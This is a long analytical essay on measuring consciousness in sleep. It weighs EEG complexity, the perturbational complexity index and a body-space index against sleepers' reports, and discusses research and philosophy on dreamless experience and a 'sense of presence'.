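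Wong, Noreika and colleagues suggest that their matching removed a difference in sleep depth that had produced the earlier results. This is plausible, but they matched sleep stages and timing and did not directly match the amount of slow activity. Matching is also a problem if, as integrated information theory holds, slow waves are part of the reason sleepers lose consciousness. Comparing people with equal slow-wave activity would then remove the cause of the difference the researchers were looking for, so a null result would be expected even if the theory were right.

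### Complexity without a pulse

Researchers can also apply Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind PCI, directly to the spontaneous EEG. Unlike PCI, this does not show how one part of the cortex affects another, but it needs only a few seconds of data, so it can measure the same moments that a sleeper's report describes.

Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, measured EEG complexity in 27 people who had slept three hours less than usual the night before. On a scale where a randomly shuffled signal scores about 1, complexity averaged 0.54 in wakefulness, 0.53 in REM sleep, 0.50 in N2 and 0.45 in N3. On their own, these results would look like good evidence that complexity is a marker of consciousness.

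The researchers then compared 99 awakenings from N2, using the last half minute of EEG from the back of the head. Complexity was 0.467 before dreams with recalled content, 0.468 before dreams with forgotten content and 0.461 before no-experience reports. These differences were far from significant. Among the 73 dreams with recalled content, complexity was also unrelated to how vivid, varied or perceptual the dreamers said they were. An earlier study by the same group had found higher complexity with more perceptual dreams, but this one did not.

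The comparison with no-experience reports is weak because there were only ten of them. It could have missed a difference about half as large as the one between N2 and N3. The ratings are a better test because they came from many more awakenings, and they show no sign that complexity increases with the richness of a dream.

Aamodt and colleagues argue that complexity of this kind is more likely than PCI to reflect what a person is experiencing at the time, while PCI reflects the brain's capacity for integration and differentiation. The null result therefore does not show that PCI would also fail to vary with reports, but it does show that a measure can distinguish wakefulness from deep sleep, and REM sleep from NREM sleep, without detectably varying with experience within a stage. Most of the evidence for PCI is its success in distinguishing states, and such success is not enough to establish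 that a measure tracks experience.

### Predicting reports from many laboratories

Small samples limit all of these studies. Wong and colleagues' 2025 dream database, which combines 20 datasets, partly addresses this. They trained classifiers to predict from three electrodes whether a sleeper would report an experience with recalled content or no experience. The NREM recordings came from 456 awakenings with a reported experience and 252 without, and the REM recordings from 282 with and 51 without.

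The classifiers did better than chance in both NREM and REM sleep, but not by much. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.586 in NREM and 0.700 in REM, where 0.5 is chance.

Even the small success in NREM sleep may partly reflect sleep depth. The analysis combined N1, N2 and N3, and people report experiences much more often from N1 than from N3. A classifier could therefore gain some accuracy just by recognising light sleep. The same problem affects another result from the database, in which an automatic sleep-scoring program rated NREM sleep as closer to wakefulness when a report of experience followed. The researchers suggest that NREM dreams may come from "covert wake", but N1 is closer to wakefulness than N3 is, so the mix of stages could produce the same result.

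The REM result is harder to explain this way, because trains of slow waves do not define depth in REM sleep as they do in NREM sleep. If more data confirm the result, something in the EEG other than NREM depth must be related to whether people report experiences. With only 51 no-experience reports from REM sleep, it is too early to say what that is.

### From sleepers to patients: the body-space index

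A newer marker of consciousness relies on the brain combining touch more strongly with sounds near the body than with distant ones. Bertoni, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states*, propose that this process supports a basic sense of being a self with a body and can therefore reveal consciousness.

They played short bursts of noise from loudspeakers 30 or 130 centimetres above a volunteer's chest, sometimes together with a weak electrical pulse to the skin. They measured brain rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second during the following second and calculated

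index = (near sound − far sound) − (near sound with touch − far sound with touch)

Each term is the strength of the rhythm in one condition. Nearby sounds combined with touch weaken the rhythm, so the index is positive when the sound's distance affects the rhythm more with touch than without it. The index was positive in 13 of 15 awake volunteers.

Thirteen of the volunteers also provided usable data from a night of sleep, during which the researchers woke them about nine times. In the last 20 seconds before awakenings from NREM sleep, the index was close to its waking value if the sleeper reported a dream, and significantly lower if the sleeper reported no experience. It was similar whether or not the sleeper could recall the dream's content. The brain still responded to the stimuli before reports of no experience, so the lower index does not mean the stimuli failed to reach the cortex.

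This evidence is weak. The no-experience result uses only 62 stimuli from all the sleepers together, and the index compares four conditions. Each condition therefore has at most about 15 stimuli, or little more than one per person. The researchers also combined N2 and N3, although volunteers reported no experience after 50% of awakenings from N3 and only 22% from N2, so the no-experience group probably contained more deep sleep. A marker of consciousness should be clearest in REM sleep, where volunteers reported dreams after 88% of awakenings, but the index was not significantly above zero there. The researchers had few REM recordings, however.

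They nevertheless concluded that the index can identify consciousness, and applied it to 72 brain-injured patients. Patients with a higher index showed more signs of consciousness when doctors examined them (r = 0.35) and had recovered further by the time they left the unit (r = 0.43). The index still predicted recovery after the researchers allowed for the patients' behaviour at the time of the recording. With a cut-off chosen using the same patients' data, it picked out about a third of those who later did well and wrongly picked out one who did not.

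These results may make the index useful for predicting recovery, whatever it measures. But the researchers rely on the sleepers to interpret an individual value as evidence of consciousness, describing a positive index as resembling healthy wakefulness and a negative one as "akin to unconscious sleep". A patient with a negative index is thus similar to a small group of sleepers who said they had experienced nothing and who were probably, on average, more deeply asleep than the dreamers.

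### Sleep depth, experience and memory

The complexity of the spontaneous EEG varies with sleep depth, but so far there is no good evidence that it also varies with sleepers' reports within a stage. The response to a magnetic pulse and slow activity at the back of the brain seem to vary with reports to some extent, but nobody has yet shown this among sleepers with the same amount of slow activity. For PCI, nobody has done even the simpler test of comparing reports within a stage.

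The location of the effect could help separate experience from depth of sleep. If no-experience reports came only from generally deeper sleep, slow activity should be stronger across much of the cortex, but if experience depends on a particular region, slow activity there should matter most. The 2017 study points to the back of the brain, but according to Wong, Noreika and colleagues, three other studies found the difference in slow activity further forward. *EEG microstates of dreams* cites another study that found it across the whole head. These studies used fewer electrodes and defined dreaming in different ways, so they do not refute the posterior hot zone, but they leave its location uncertain.

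A better experiment would measure slow activity just before each awakening and compare reports from moments when its overall level was the same but its location in the brain differed. Nieminen and colleagues recommend something similar for studies using magnetic pulses, because the size of the brain's response also depends on the slow waves already under way when the pulse arrives.

If all the sleepers who reported no experience had been dreaming normally and forgot the dream only as they woke, their brain activity before waking should have matched that of sleepers who reported dreaming. Nieminen and colleagues found a difference, which suggests that at least some of those who reported no experience were already in a different state. They may have been unconscious, or they may have had a fainter experience or one that their brains were not storing in memory.

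Forgetting would also make the difference look smaller than it is. Suppose a fraction m of the sleepers who reported nothing had been dreaming like the others. The measured difference would then be (1 − m) times the difference between dreamers and those who had not dreamed. If half had forgotten a dream, researchers would measure half of the real difference. This may be one reason the results are weak and vary between studies.

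Some sleepers who reported no experience may have had a minimal one, without content, and answered "nothing". If many did, the larger slow wave would distinguish experience with content from experience without it, and losing consciousness might require a further change that none of these comparisons could detect.

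## Sleepers who report nothing except a sense of presence

Some sleepers who say "nothing" may have had a minimal experience that they did not think to mention. Support for this idea used to come mainly from philosophical arguments and meditators' accounts. In a study published in 2026, researchers questioned ordinary sleepers, who reported feeling a sense of presence in about half of the cases where they had first reported nothing.

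### The argument for experience without dreaming

Windt and colleagues define dreaming as immersion in a hallucinated world. A person can have a thought or feel a pain without such immersion, so a dreamless sleeper can still be conscious.

This step establishes less than it may seem to, because researchers who use serial awakening already count a passing thought or a static image as an experience, so they don't put a sleeper who reports one in the no-experience group. Windt (2015) acknowledges in *Just in Time* that most researchers accept that such experiences occur. The dispute is about sleepers who have no images or thoughts at all.

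The next premise is that people who remember nothing from a period may still have been conscious during it. Thompson argues for this in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015) using the example of amnesia after anaesthesia, but notes that sleep and anaesthesia are different conditions. The example shows that it is unsafe to infer a lack of experience from a lack of memory, but it does not show how often the inference fails in sleep.

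Thompson also criticises the standard question of what was "going through your mind" because it directs attention to objects of awareness, such as thoughts and images. A sleeper who had felt only calm, or only present, could truthfully answer "nothing". Thompson would ask what the sleeper had been feeling, and whether sleep had been peaceful and clear, restless, or without any felt quality. Stucky suggests that asking about dreams may also miss such subtle experiences.

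Windt and colleagues conclude that what researchers call dreamless sleep probably does not always involve a loss of consciousness. They think the sleeping brain's continued processing of memories makes continued experience more plausible. This is weak support, because memory processing may not require experience, and Thompson notes that researchers usually think it happens unconsciously. Windt and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether sleep also contains periods of unconsciousness.

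### Three kinds of dreamless experience

Windt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of experience that a dreamless sleeper might have. One consists of thoughts and isolated images, sounds or sensations of movement that are not part of a dream world. These are common as people fall asleep and during NREM sleep.

Another kind of dreamless experience consists of perceptions and bodily sensations that depend mainly on real stimuli. Dreams sometimes incorporate such stimuli, like the sound of an alarm clock, but the brain generates most of the dream world. In one recorded case of sleepwalking, a man stood up in bed during N3 and raised his arm, and later explained that he had been trying to support a collapsing roof. Windt and colleagues count this as a dream because he seems to have been immersed in a scene unrelated to his bedroom. A person who drives while sleepwalking may instead be perceiving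 the real road, which would be a dreamless experience.

The remaining kind has no specific content. The sleeper has no images, thoughts or sense of being a particular person, but there is still something it is like to be asleep. Windt and colleagues suggest that the experience might be a feeling of being alive, or a sense of the present moment and perhaps of duration. In *Just in Time*, Windt develops the second idea as "pure subjective temporality", an experience of time and nothing else, and suggests that it may be the simplest possible form of consciousness.

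Some experienced meditators describe such a state as "witnessing-sleep". Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022) explored it in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, a qualitative study of awareness without an object. When researchers wake people from N2 or REM sleep, those with insomnia are more likely than good sleepers to say they were already awake. Windt and colleagues suggest that some of them may have noticed a dreamless experience and mistaken it for wakefulness.

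Meditators and people with insomnia may not be typical sleepers. Windt and colleagues therefore recommended turning their categories into specific questions and asking those questions in serial awakening studies.

### A second question for ordinary sleepers

Michalak and colleagues asked one such question in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (2026). They combined data from two experiments with 44 healthy adults, who spent 196 nights in the laboratory wearing 256 electrodes. In one experiment, participants completed two hours of tasks before bed. In the other, the researchers sometimes presented a brief light, sound or vibration during sleep, but they left awakenings that involved these stimuli out of this analysis.

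A 1.5-second alarm woke participants after at least five minutes of stable N2 sleep. The researchers avoided waking people from other stages so as to disturb their sleep less. They also waited at least ten minutes after any REM sleep so that memories of earlier dreams would be less likely to carry over. They recorded 1,024 awakenings from N2.

After each awakening, participants heard a recorded question asking what had been going through their minds just before they woke. In 432 cases (42%), they described an experience; in 364 (36%), they said they had experienced something but could not recall what; and in 228 (22%), they reported no experience.

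In earlier work by Siclari and colleagues, the interview ended when a participant reported no experience. Michalak and colleagues followed such reports by asking whether the participant had felt a sense of presence before waking, which they defined as a feeling of being alive, or an awareness of the present moment or of time passing. They counted participants who said no as having been unconscious. Participants were already familiar with the question, because the researchers had explained every term in advance and participants had practised with the questionnaire at home for a week.

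On average, participants assigned half of their no-experience reports to complete unconsciousness and half to a sense of presence. But the standard deviation between people was large, at 37 percentage points. It would have been about 50 if half the participants had always chosen presence and the rest had always chosen unconsciousness. Many people must therefore have leaned strongly towards one answer, though some gave both.

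Some of this spread is probably due to chance. Participants gave only about five no-experience reports each, and if they had answered each time by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would still have been about 22 points. It would be larger for people with only one or two reports.

Stucky's analysis of 151 people in the dream database also found that individuals differed in how often they reported nothing from NREM sleep. Chance, age, sex and differences between studies could not fully explain this variation. It could reflect how often people are conscious during sleep, how well they remember, or how they interpret the question.

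### Why the two answers probably track something real

After every awakening, participants also rated how deeply they had been sleeping before the alarm and how sleepy they felt on waking, using five-point scales. The ratings followed this pattern:

| Answer | How deep sleep had felt | Sleepiness on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with recalled content | Deep | Lower |
| Experience without recalled content | Deep | Lower |
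| Sense of presence only | Shallowest | Lower |
| Complete unconsciousness | Deep | Highest |

Participants rated their sleep about 0.6 points deeper and themselves about 0.3 points sleepier when they chose unconsciousness than when they chose presence. If they had chosen between the two at random, the ratings should have been about the same. The difference in depth is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the difference in sleepiness is weaker, but that difference is still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

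The ratings also make it unlikely that most people who reported a sense of presence had forgotten an ordinary dream. If they had, their sleep should have felt about as deep as that of people who remembered a dream or knew they had forgotten one, but it felt considerably shallower. They were about as sleepy as the dreamers and less sleepy than people who said they had been unconscious, so their combination of ratings differed from that of either group.

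Overall, when participants reported no experience, their sleep had felt slightly shallower than when they reported one, although many people think of dreamless sleep as the deepest kind. The no-experience reports that described only a sense of presence account for this difference, because sleep felt deep when participants said they had been unconscious.

Sleep in the study also felt deeper with vivid, immersive dreams and shallower with reflective, thought-like experiences. The researchers asked people who could not recall an experience whether they seemed to have forgotten something rich and detailed. In about 70% of cases they did not have that impression, and in those cases their sleep had felt shallower. Windt and colleagues suggested in 2016 that some white dreams are accurate reports of a very simple experience, with little to forget. The new result fits that suggestion, although people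 can also forget how rich a dream was.

However, each person gave these ratings moments after answering the question about presence. Someone who has just reported being unconscious may rate their sleep as deep to be consistent. Sleepiness ratings are less prone to this, since people can judge how sleepy they feel now without working out what happened before the alarm. But the depth and sleepiness ratings were correlated, so they are not independent checks. They are good evidence that the answers about presence were not random, but weaker evidence that they described experiences accurately.

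### Could the question have created the experience?

The follow-up question offered only two answers. Neither would have been correct for someone who had completely forgotten a dream, because that person had been conscious but had experienced more than a sense of presence. People who were unsure also had to choose. By contrast, Nieminen and colleagues discarded answers when the sleeper was unsure. Michalak and colleagues asked for confidence ratings only when participants reported an experience.

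Some participants had probably forgotten a dream. Stucky found that people recalled less when an alarm woke them, and that recall was about 14 percentage points lower in the laboratory than at home and 9 points lower in studies lasting several days. All three conditions applied here. In the study by Siclari and colleagues, one volunteer's reports of no experience rose from none on the first night of a series to 30% on later nights. More tiring nights may have made this person unconscious more often, or may only have made experiences harder to remember.

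Guessing would not necessarily explain the even split. Suppose a fraction g of the answers were guesses, divided equally between the two options, and a fraction r of the remaining answers were "presence". Then

share of presence answers = g/2 + (1 − g) × r

If the total is one half, r must also be one half unless everyone guessed. Guessing would reduce the number of informative answers without changing how they split. But if people who were unsure preferred one option, the true split could be quite different.

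A more serious concern is suggestion, because direct questions can greatly change what people report about their sleep. Windt describes a study in which participants reported ten times as many dream emotions when asked about them line by line as earlier studies had found in free descriptions. Windt attributes the difference to people leaving emotions out of free descriptions, and they may leave out a sense of presence too. But direct questions can also lead people to report something they did not experience, and a higher number of positive answers is consistent with either explanation.

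The broad definition of presence makes this problem worse. Participants could say yes if they had felt alive, had been aware of the present moment or had noticed time passing. Most people know on waking that time has passed, and a sleepy participant might confuse this knowledge with having felt time pass. Still, participants said no about half the time, so the question did not always produce a yes. Researchers could measure the effect of wording by asking some participants whether they had felt present and others whether they had been unconscious.

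The feeling might also arise during waking. Thompson quotes a passage in which Marcel Proust's narrator wakes from deep sleep with only a bare "sense of existence", not knowing where or even who he is. Thompson thinks this feeling may be a trace of an awareness already present during sleep, but it could equally begin at the moment of waking. The definition that Michalak and colleagues used includes the feeling of being alive that Thompson describes on waking, so participants could easily have attributed that feeling to the moments before the alarm.

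The sleep scientist J. Allan Hobson, whom Thompson also quotes, raised a similar doubt about the thoughts people report after deep sleep, suggesting that the upheaval of waking might produce them. If waking also produces the sense of presence, that could even explain the ratings. Someone who becomes alert quickly would feel less sleepy, have a clearer sense of being alive, and perhaps conclude that their sleep had been shallow. Someone who wakes slowly might not notice the feeling. Participants were told to describe only the time before the alarm, which makes this mistake less likely, but they may not be able to separate two moments so close together.

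### N2 only, and no comparison of brain activity

Michalak and colleagues studied only N2, so they did not measure how often people have a sense of presence in N3. The six sleepers who helped to establish the perturbational complexity index in 2013 were in N3, and no one asked them whether they had felt a sense of presence. If a sense of presence usually accompanies shallow sleep, it may be less common in N3. But Stucky did not find significantly more reports of no experience in N3 than in N2, so it is risky to assume that experience simply fades as slow waves increase. Michalak and colleagues recommend extending their method to N3 and REM sleep.

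They also did not report whether brain activity differed between presence and unconsciousness. They measured slow activity and fast activity (25 to 50 cycles per second) in the two minutes before each awakening, but combined all the no-experience reports, so the recordings cannot yet support the distinction that participants made.

In the combined analysis, fast activity was associated with sleep that felt shallower, and slow activity with sleep that felt deeper. Both associations were stronger when participants reported no experience than when they reported one. Since the people who reported presence had felt less deeply asleep, they may have had more fast activity and less slow activity than people who reported unconsciousness. But this is an inference from two separate results, and a direct comparison could contradict it.

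A direct comparison would help because neither the question nor waking up can affect the EEG recorded before the alarm. If that EEG predicted participants' answers, guessing or suggestion alone could not explain them. Waking could still influence the answers, because people in lighter sleep may wake more quickly and notice their first feelings more clearly. Researchers would therefore need to compare sleepers with similar amounts of slow activity, as in other comparisons within a sleep stage.

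Michalak and colleagues compare the sense of presence to mind blanking, in which an awake person reports an empty mind. But research on mind blanking supports more than one interpretation. In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people a repetitive task and interrupted them every 40 to 70 seconds to ask about their state of mind. Participants reported mind blanking at 16% of the interruptions. Just before these reports, they responded more slowly and missed more stimuli than when focused on the task, and distant parts of the cortex shared less information.

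Munoz-Musat and colleagues interpret mind blanking as a possible "genuine gap" in the contents of consciousness. If the comparison with sleep is sound, sleepers who report only a sense of presence might also have had such a gap. But experience may continue without content. An awake person whose mind is blank may still feel awake and present, and the participants did not have to say whether they did. Munoz-Musat and colleagues class deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma as unconscious states, and they chose their brain measures partly because earlier studies had found that these measures change in those states. Their interpretation therefore cannot independently establish that deep sleep lacks a sense of presence.

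### The case for unconscious sleep

The same study also provides evidence that people are sometimes unconscious in sleep. Participants knew what the researchers meant by a sense of presence, had practised the questionnaire and only had to say yes to report one, but in about half of the no-experience reports they said it had been absent. Someone who accepts the positive answers as evidence of experience needs a good reason to reject the negative ones.

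Windt argues that dream researchers generally have to trust reports of dreaming and reports of not dreaming equally, if both were collected under good conditions, to find out how often people dream in each stage of sleep. If they trusted only reports of dreaming, they could show that dreams occur but not how often, because anyone who reported no dream might still have had one. Windt allows researchers to distrust a report when they have independent evidence against it. Stucky's findings about alarms and laboratories are such evidence, but they suggest that people forget some experiences, not that every report of no experience is wrong.

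Sleepers who say they felt present may be remembering an experience. Unconsciousness involves no experience to remember, so sleepers who say they were unconscious must be inferring it from finding nothing in memory.

Philosophers in classical India debated a version of this problem when they discussed what people mean when they wake and say, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything." The Yoga and Advaita Vedānta schools held that this report is a memory. Since people can remember only what they have experienced, there must have been some awareness during sleep. The Nyāya school replied that people infer on waking that they knew nothing, because they were in a special state in which their senses and minds had shut down.

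Advaita Vedānta philosophers objected that this inference is circular. If my only reason for believing that my mind had shut down is that I knew nothing, I have assumed what I was trying to prove. An EEG partly avoids this circularity because it can show that the person was asleep, but sleep does not rule out experience. To conclude that there was no experience, the sleeper must also assume that an experience would have left a memory, which is the assumption behind the rule that no report means no consciousness.

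The argument for awareness also has a gap. People may infer that they slept peacefully from feeling rested, and Thompson accepts that such impressions can be mistaken, arguing only that some could be genuine memories. Even a genuine memory would not show that awareness lasted all night, because the sleeper could have been unconscious between the moments they remember. Advaita Vedānta holds that awareness never stops in sleep, but it bases this on the view that the self *is* consciousness, which neither the reports nor the 2026 study can establish.

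The follow-up question makes a report of unconsciousness more reliable, although the report is still an inference rather than a memory. People who look only for thoughts and images may overlook a sense of presence, so they have better grounds for saying "unconscious" if they know to look for one, check immediately after waking and still find nothing. The strongest evidence comes from participants who reported unconsciousness on some occasions and a sense of presence on others, because they had shown that they could recognise a sense of presence when they thought they had felt one. They could still have forgotten it, especially if they were very sleepy, as people who reported unconsciousness tended to be.

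The estimated rate of unconsciousness depends greatly on how researchers count these answers. In the 2026 study, 58% of awakenings from N2 produced no recalled content. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* uses the same percentage, from earlier data, as the rate of unconsciousness in N2. But only 22% of the 2026 awakenings produced a no-experience report. If about half of those reports involved a sense of presence, participants said they had been completely unconscious in about 11% of awakenings.

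## What happens to the cut-off if some reference sleepers were conscious

The 0.31 cut-off separated everyone who reported an experience from everyone who did not. If some of the people who reported nothing had a minimal experience, the cut-off would still separate the same two groups, but the low-scoring group would include both conscious and unconscious people.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers measure PCI in 100 people whom they label conscious and 50 whom they label unconscious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The 100 score above 0.31 and the 50 score below it, so the cut-off seems to have perfect sensitivity and specificity. Now suppose that 25 of the 50 actually had a minimal experience. Nobody's score changes, but the correct labels do:

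| | Conscious | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| PCI above 0.31 | 100 | 0 |
| PCI of 0.31 or below | 25 | 25 |

There are now 125 conscious people, of whom 100 score high, so sensitivity falls from 100% to 80%. All 25 unconscious people score low, so specificity stays at 100%. Everyone with a high score is still conscious, but only 25 of the 50 people with low scores are unconscious.

The 80% figure makes the index look better than it is, because it averages two different groups. The index detects all 100 people with ordinary experiences and none of the 25 with minimal ones. Adding more awake people to the sample would raise the average without making the index any better at detecting minimal experience.

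If some reference sleepers were conscious, a low score becomes weaker evidence of unconsciousness, but a high score remains just as strong evidence of consciousness. Only the label "unconscious" is in doubt, so correcting it moves sleepers from the unconscious group to the conscious one. All of them scored below the cut-off, so they become missed cases, and the correction adds no false alarms.

Even so, the correction makes the specificity less certain, because it now depends on 25 people instead of 50. If none of 50 unconscious people scores high, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence). With 25 people, it could be as high as 11%. If all 50 had been conscious, researchers would have no unconscious people from whom to calculate specificity. A high score would still resemble the scores of people who report experiences, but researchers would have no evidence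 that unconscious people score lower.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what share of the reference group was asleep. In the 2013 study by Casali and colleagues, only 6 of the 24 healthy volunteers with low scores were asleep, and the others were under anaesthesia. If three of the six had a minimal experience, sensitivity would be 32 out of 35 (91%), and a low score would correctly indicate unconsciousness in 21 of 24 people (88%). If all six did, the figures would be 84% and 75%. These calculations assume that everyone under anaesthesia was unconscious, which is also uncertain.

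### Why one half is not an estimate

The hypothetical share of one half matches a finding by Michalak and colleagues that about half of no-experience reports from N2 sleep came from people who had felt a sense of presence. But we can't assume the same share among the sleepers used to set the PCI cut-off.

The true share among the six sleepers of 2013 could be anything from none to all. They were in N3, where nobody has asked the same question. They also gave no reports, so there are no reports of no experience to divide in half, and some of them might have described a dream if woken. The share in N2 varied so much between people that six could easily differ from the average. A report also covers only the last moments before waking, while a PCI recording covers several minutes.

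If m is the unknown share of the low-scoring group that was conscious, the invented example gives

sensitivity = 100 / (100 + 50m)

chance that a low score is right = 1 − m

As m rises from 10% to 90%, sensitivity falls from 95% to 69%, while the share of people with low scores who are unconscious falls from 90% to 10%. Sensitivity changes slowly because the 100 people with ordinary experiences make up most of the conscious people used to calculate it. It can therefore remain fairly high even when nearly everyone with a low score is conscious.

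### Would a different cut-off help?

Whether researchers could repair the cut-off by moving it depends on what PCI does during a minimal experience.

Suppose that sleepers with a minimal experience have the same low values as unconscious sleepers. In the invented example, a cut-off low enough to classify 15 of the 25 minimally conscious people as conscious would also misclassify about 15 of the 25 unconscious people. Sensitivity would rise to 92%, but specificity would drop to 40%. A high score would be right for only 115 of 130 people (88%). Of the 20 people still below the cut-off, 10 would be unconscious, so a low score would be right half the time, as before.

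A lower cut-off would work if minimal experience raised PCI slightly, say from 0.22 to 0.27. The 2013 data suggest that any such rise would be small. PCI in the sleep recordings averaged 0.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. If half the recordings came from people with a minimal experience, the averages of the two halves could differ by at most about 0.05, because a larger difference would have spread the values more widely. PCI differed by about 0.3 between sleep and wakefulness. Setting a lower cut-off within such a narrow range would require very precise measurements, and reports from sleepers to show where it belonged.

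Minimal experience might instead occur in short periods when the brain's response is complex, and averaging over the whole recording might hide them. The cut-off could then be correct for any given moment, but the recording would be too long. Lowering the cut-off would not solve this, because the averaged score would depend on how long each experience lasted.

Researchers could use existing data to test how much consciousness PCI could miss by averaging responses. They could take the 2013 sleepers, who received pulses at the same site and strength while awake and asleep, mix each person's waking and sleeping responses in known proportions, and calculate PCI for each mixture. This would show how much of a recording can come from a conscious brain before the score passes 0.31. If a mixture with 30% waking responses still scored below the cut-off, a person could score below it despite being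 conscious for 30% of the recording. The test might underestimate how much PCI could miss, because responses during a minimal experience may be less complex than waking ones.

The worst case for calibration is that all deep sleep involves some minimal experience. The cut-off would then separate richer experience from poorer, and moving it would not help, because there would be no unconscious sleepers to put below it. This seems unlikely, because people who understand the idea of a sense of presence often say they had none while asleep. But those people were in N2 rather than deep sleep, and they could have forgotten.

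In that case researchers would have to find their unconscious examples elsewhere. They could use patients whose brains do not respond to the pulse at all. In the 2016 study by Casarotto and colleagues, 13 of the 43 vegetative patients had a PCI of 0, most often after oxygen deprivation. These patients are more plausible examples of unconsciousness than healthy sleepers are. But they couldn't describe their experience afterwards, and a missing response can also mean that the cortex under the coil is damaged.

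### Measuring rich experience instead

A defender of PCI could accept that minimal experience occurs at low values and say that the index measures the capacity for rich or reportable experience. Some of the original wording already suggests this reading. Casali and colleagues write that PCI can assess "the capacity for consciousness", and Casarotto and colleagues use a similar phrase for vegetative patients with high scores.

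"Capacity" here must mean what the brain can support in its present condition. A person in deep sleep can wake and have rich experiences within seconds, so in the everyday sense the sleeper has the capacity for them, yet PCI is low. "Reportable" raises a similar problem, because most minimally conscious patients have a high PCI although they cannot communicate.

It is also unclear whether PCI tracks richness of experience among people who score high. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, the 2020 replication, found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more and less complex behaviour. The highest value in the study, 0.61, came from a patient who scored only 10 out of 23 on the behavioural scale. His experience may have been richer than his behaviour suggested, so the result neither supports nor refutes the proposal.

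In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, the philosopher Matthias Michel distinguishes a measure's accuracy (how close its results are to the true value) from its validity (whether it measures the intended thing at all). Moving a cut-off can improve accuracy, but if PCI measures richness, as the proposal holds, it may not be a valid measure of whether someone is conscious.

Michel illustrates the distinction with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw an image, from no experience to a clear image. People who give higher ratings also tend to identify images better, but this may be because both measures depend on clarity rather than because the scale measures how conscious people were. An image that the visual system represents more sharply would produce higher ratings and better performance even if people were no more conscious of it.

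PCI and sleep reports could agree for a similar reason. Rich dreams may involve complex interactions across the cortex and also be easy to remember, while minimal experiences may involve simpler interactions and be harder to remember. PCI would then match people's reports perfectly, as it did in the benchmark group, even if neither tracked consciousness in general. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, a 2024 review by Bayne, Seth and colleagues, including Marcello Massimini, who helped develop PCI, warns that it is often hard to tell whether a test detects consciousness or something related, such as reportability.

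Saying that PCI measures only how rich experience is would preserve much of its clinical value, but it would give up the claim that a low score indicates unconsciousness. It would also weaken PCI's support for integrated information theory as an account of what any experience requires. And it would leave out whether an experience feels good or bad, which matters morally. According to Bayne and colleagues, a popular view in ethics is that a being has moral status if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a patient with a faint but unpleasant feeling would have moral status, however simple the rest of the experience was.

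### Can a measure correct the standard it was built on?

The history of the thermometer suggests that PCI could show that a report is wrong, even though researchers used reports to validate PCI. Michel recounts in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that scientists checked the first instruments for detecting temperature against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew that sensation was unreliable, but it was good enough in ordinary cases, and the instruments matched it in those cases.

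Sensations also sometimes contradicted each other. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. At least one of those sensations must be wrong. The instruments gave a single reading. Scientists had a reason to prefer them because they did as well as sensation where it was trustworthy and better where it wasn't. Michel argues that measures of consciousness can improve in the same way, though he does not claim that they already have.

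PCI could correct some mistaken reports of no experience. If a sleeper had a PCI of 0.50 throughout a recording and then reported no experience, a forgotten dream would be a reasonable explanation. But if a sleeper has a minimal experience, scores 0.24 and reports no experience, the score is consistent with the report, so PCI can't be used to detect the error.

Bayne and Shea point out in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* that if the only reason to trust a measure is that it correlates with accepted signs of consciousness, it can never give us a reason to reject those signs, even when the two conflict. They note that researchers also justify PCI by appeal to integrated information theory. This could give PCI some independent support, but only as much as the theory itself has.

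In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, a 2025 reply to Michel, McKilliam raises a related worry about the water example. The two hands already contradict each other, and this shows that a sensation is wrong without the thermometer. Most research on consciousness has no comparable contradiction, because people's experiences can differ from one trial to the next, so different answers on different occasions may all be true.

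The 2026 sleep study contains a contradiction of roughly this kind. The same person, asked about the same moment, first reported no experience and then a sense of presence. If the person meant both answers literally, one must be false, though the contradiction does not show which. The conflict may be only verbal, since the person may have first meant "no thoughts or images", and McKilliam notes that people use such terms differently. Either way, the standard no-experience report is too imprecise to mark where experience ends.

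McKilliam's solution is to look for the best explanation of all the evidence. Suppose two buckets of water feel different but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The water could really differ in temperature, so these observations don't contradict each other. But thermometers and touch usually agree, which would be an extraordinary coincidence unless both responded to the same thing. If nobody can find a fault in the thermometer, the best explanation is that touch was wrong this time.

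He applies this reasoning to people who say they have no mental images. In other people, imagining something influences what they see next, pupils respond to imagined brightness, and frightening stories make the skin conduct electricity better. Studies have found these effects weak or missing in people who report no imagery. If someone denied having images but showed all three effects, that person might be mistaken, or might have unconscious imagery. Researchers could look for further evidence that some people have only unconscious imagery. If they found none, a mistaken report would be the better explanation.

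The same reasoning could apply to sleepers with low PCI. If several brain measures differed between those who report a sense of presence and those who report unconsciousness, even at equal sleep depth, the best explanation might be that the first group had been conscious and PCI had failed to detect this. As with imagery, the differences could also reflect unconscious processing, and further evidence would be needed to decide.

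Bayne and Shea defend a similar approach by comparing consciousness to hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from signs such as jaundice and fever. Researchers then traced patterns of signs that occurred together to different viruses, which showed that hepatitis was several diseases, and developed tests that can now correct a diagnosis based on symptoms. Minimal and rich experience could also depend on different mechanisms, of which PCI tracks only one. Bayne and Shea add that consciousness may have borderline cases, so there may be no definite answer about whether some sleepers were conscious.

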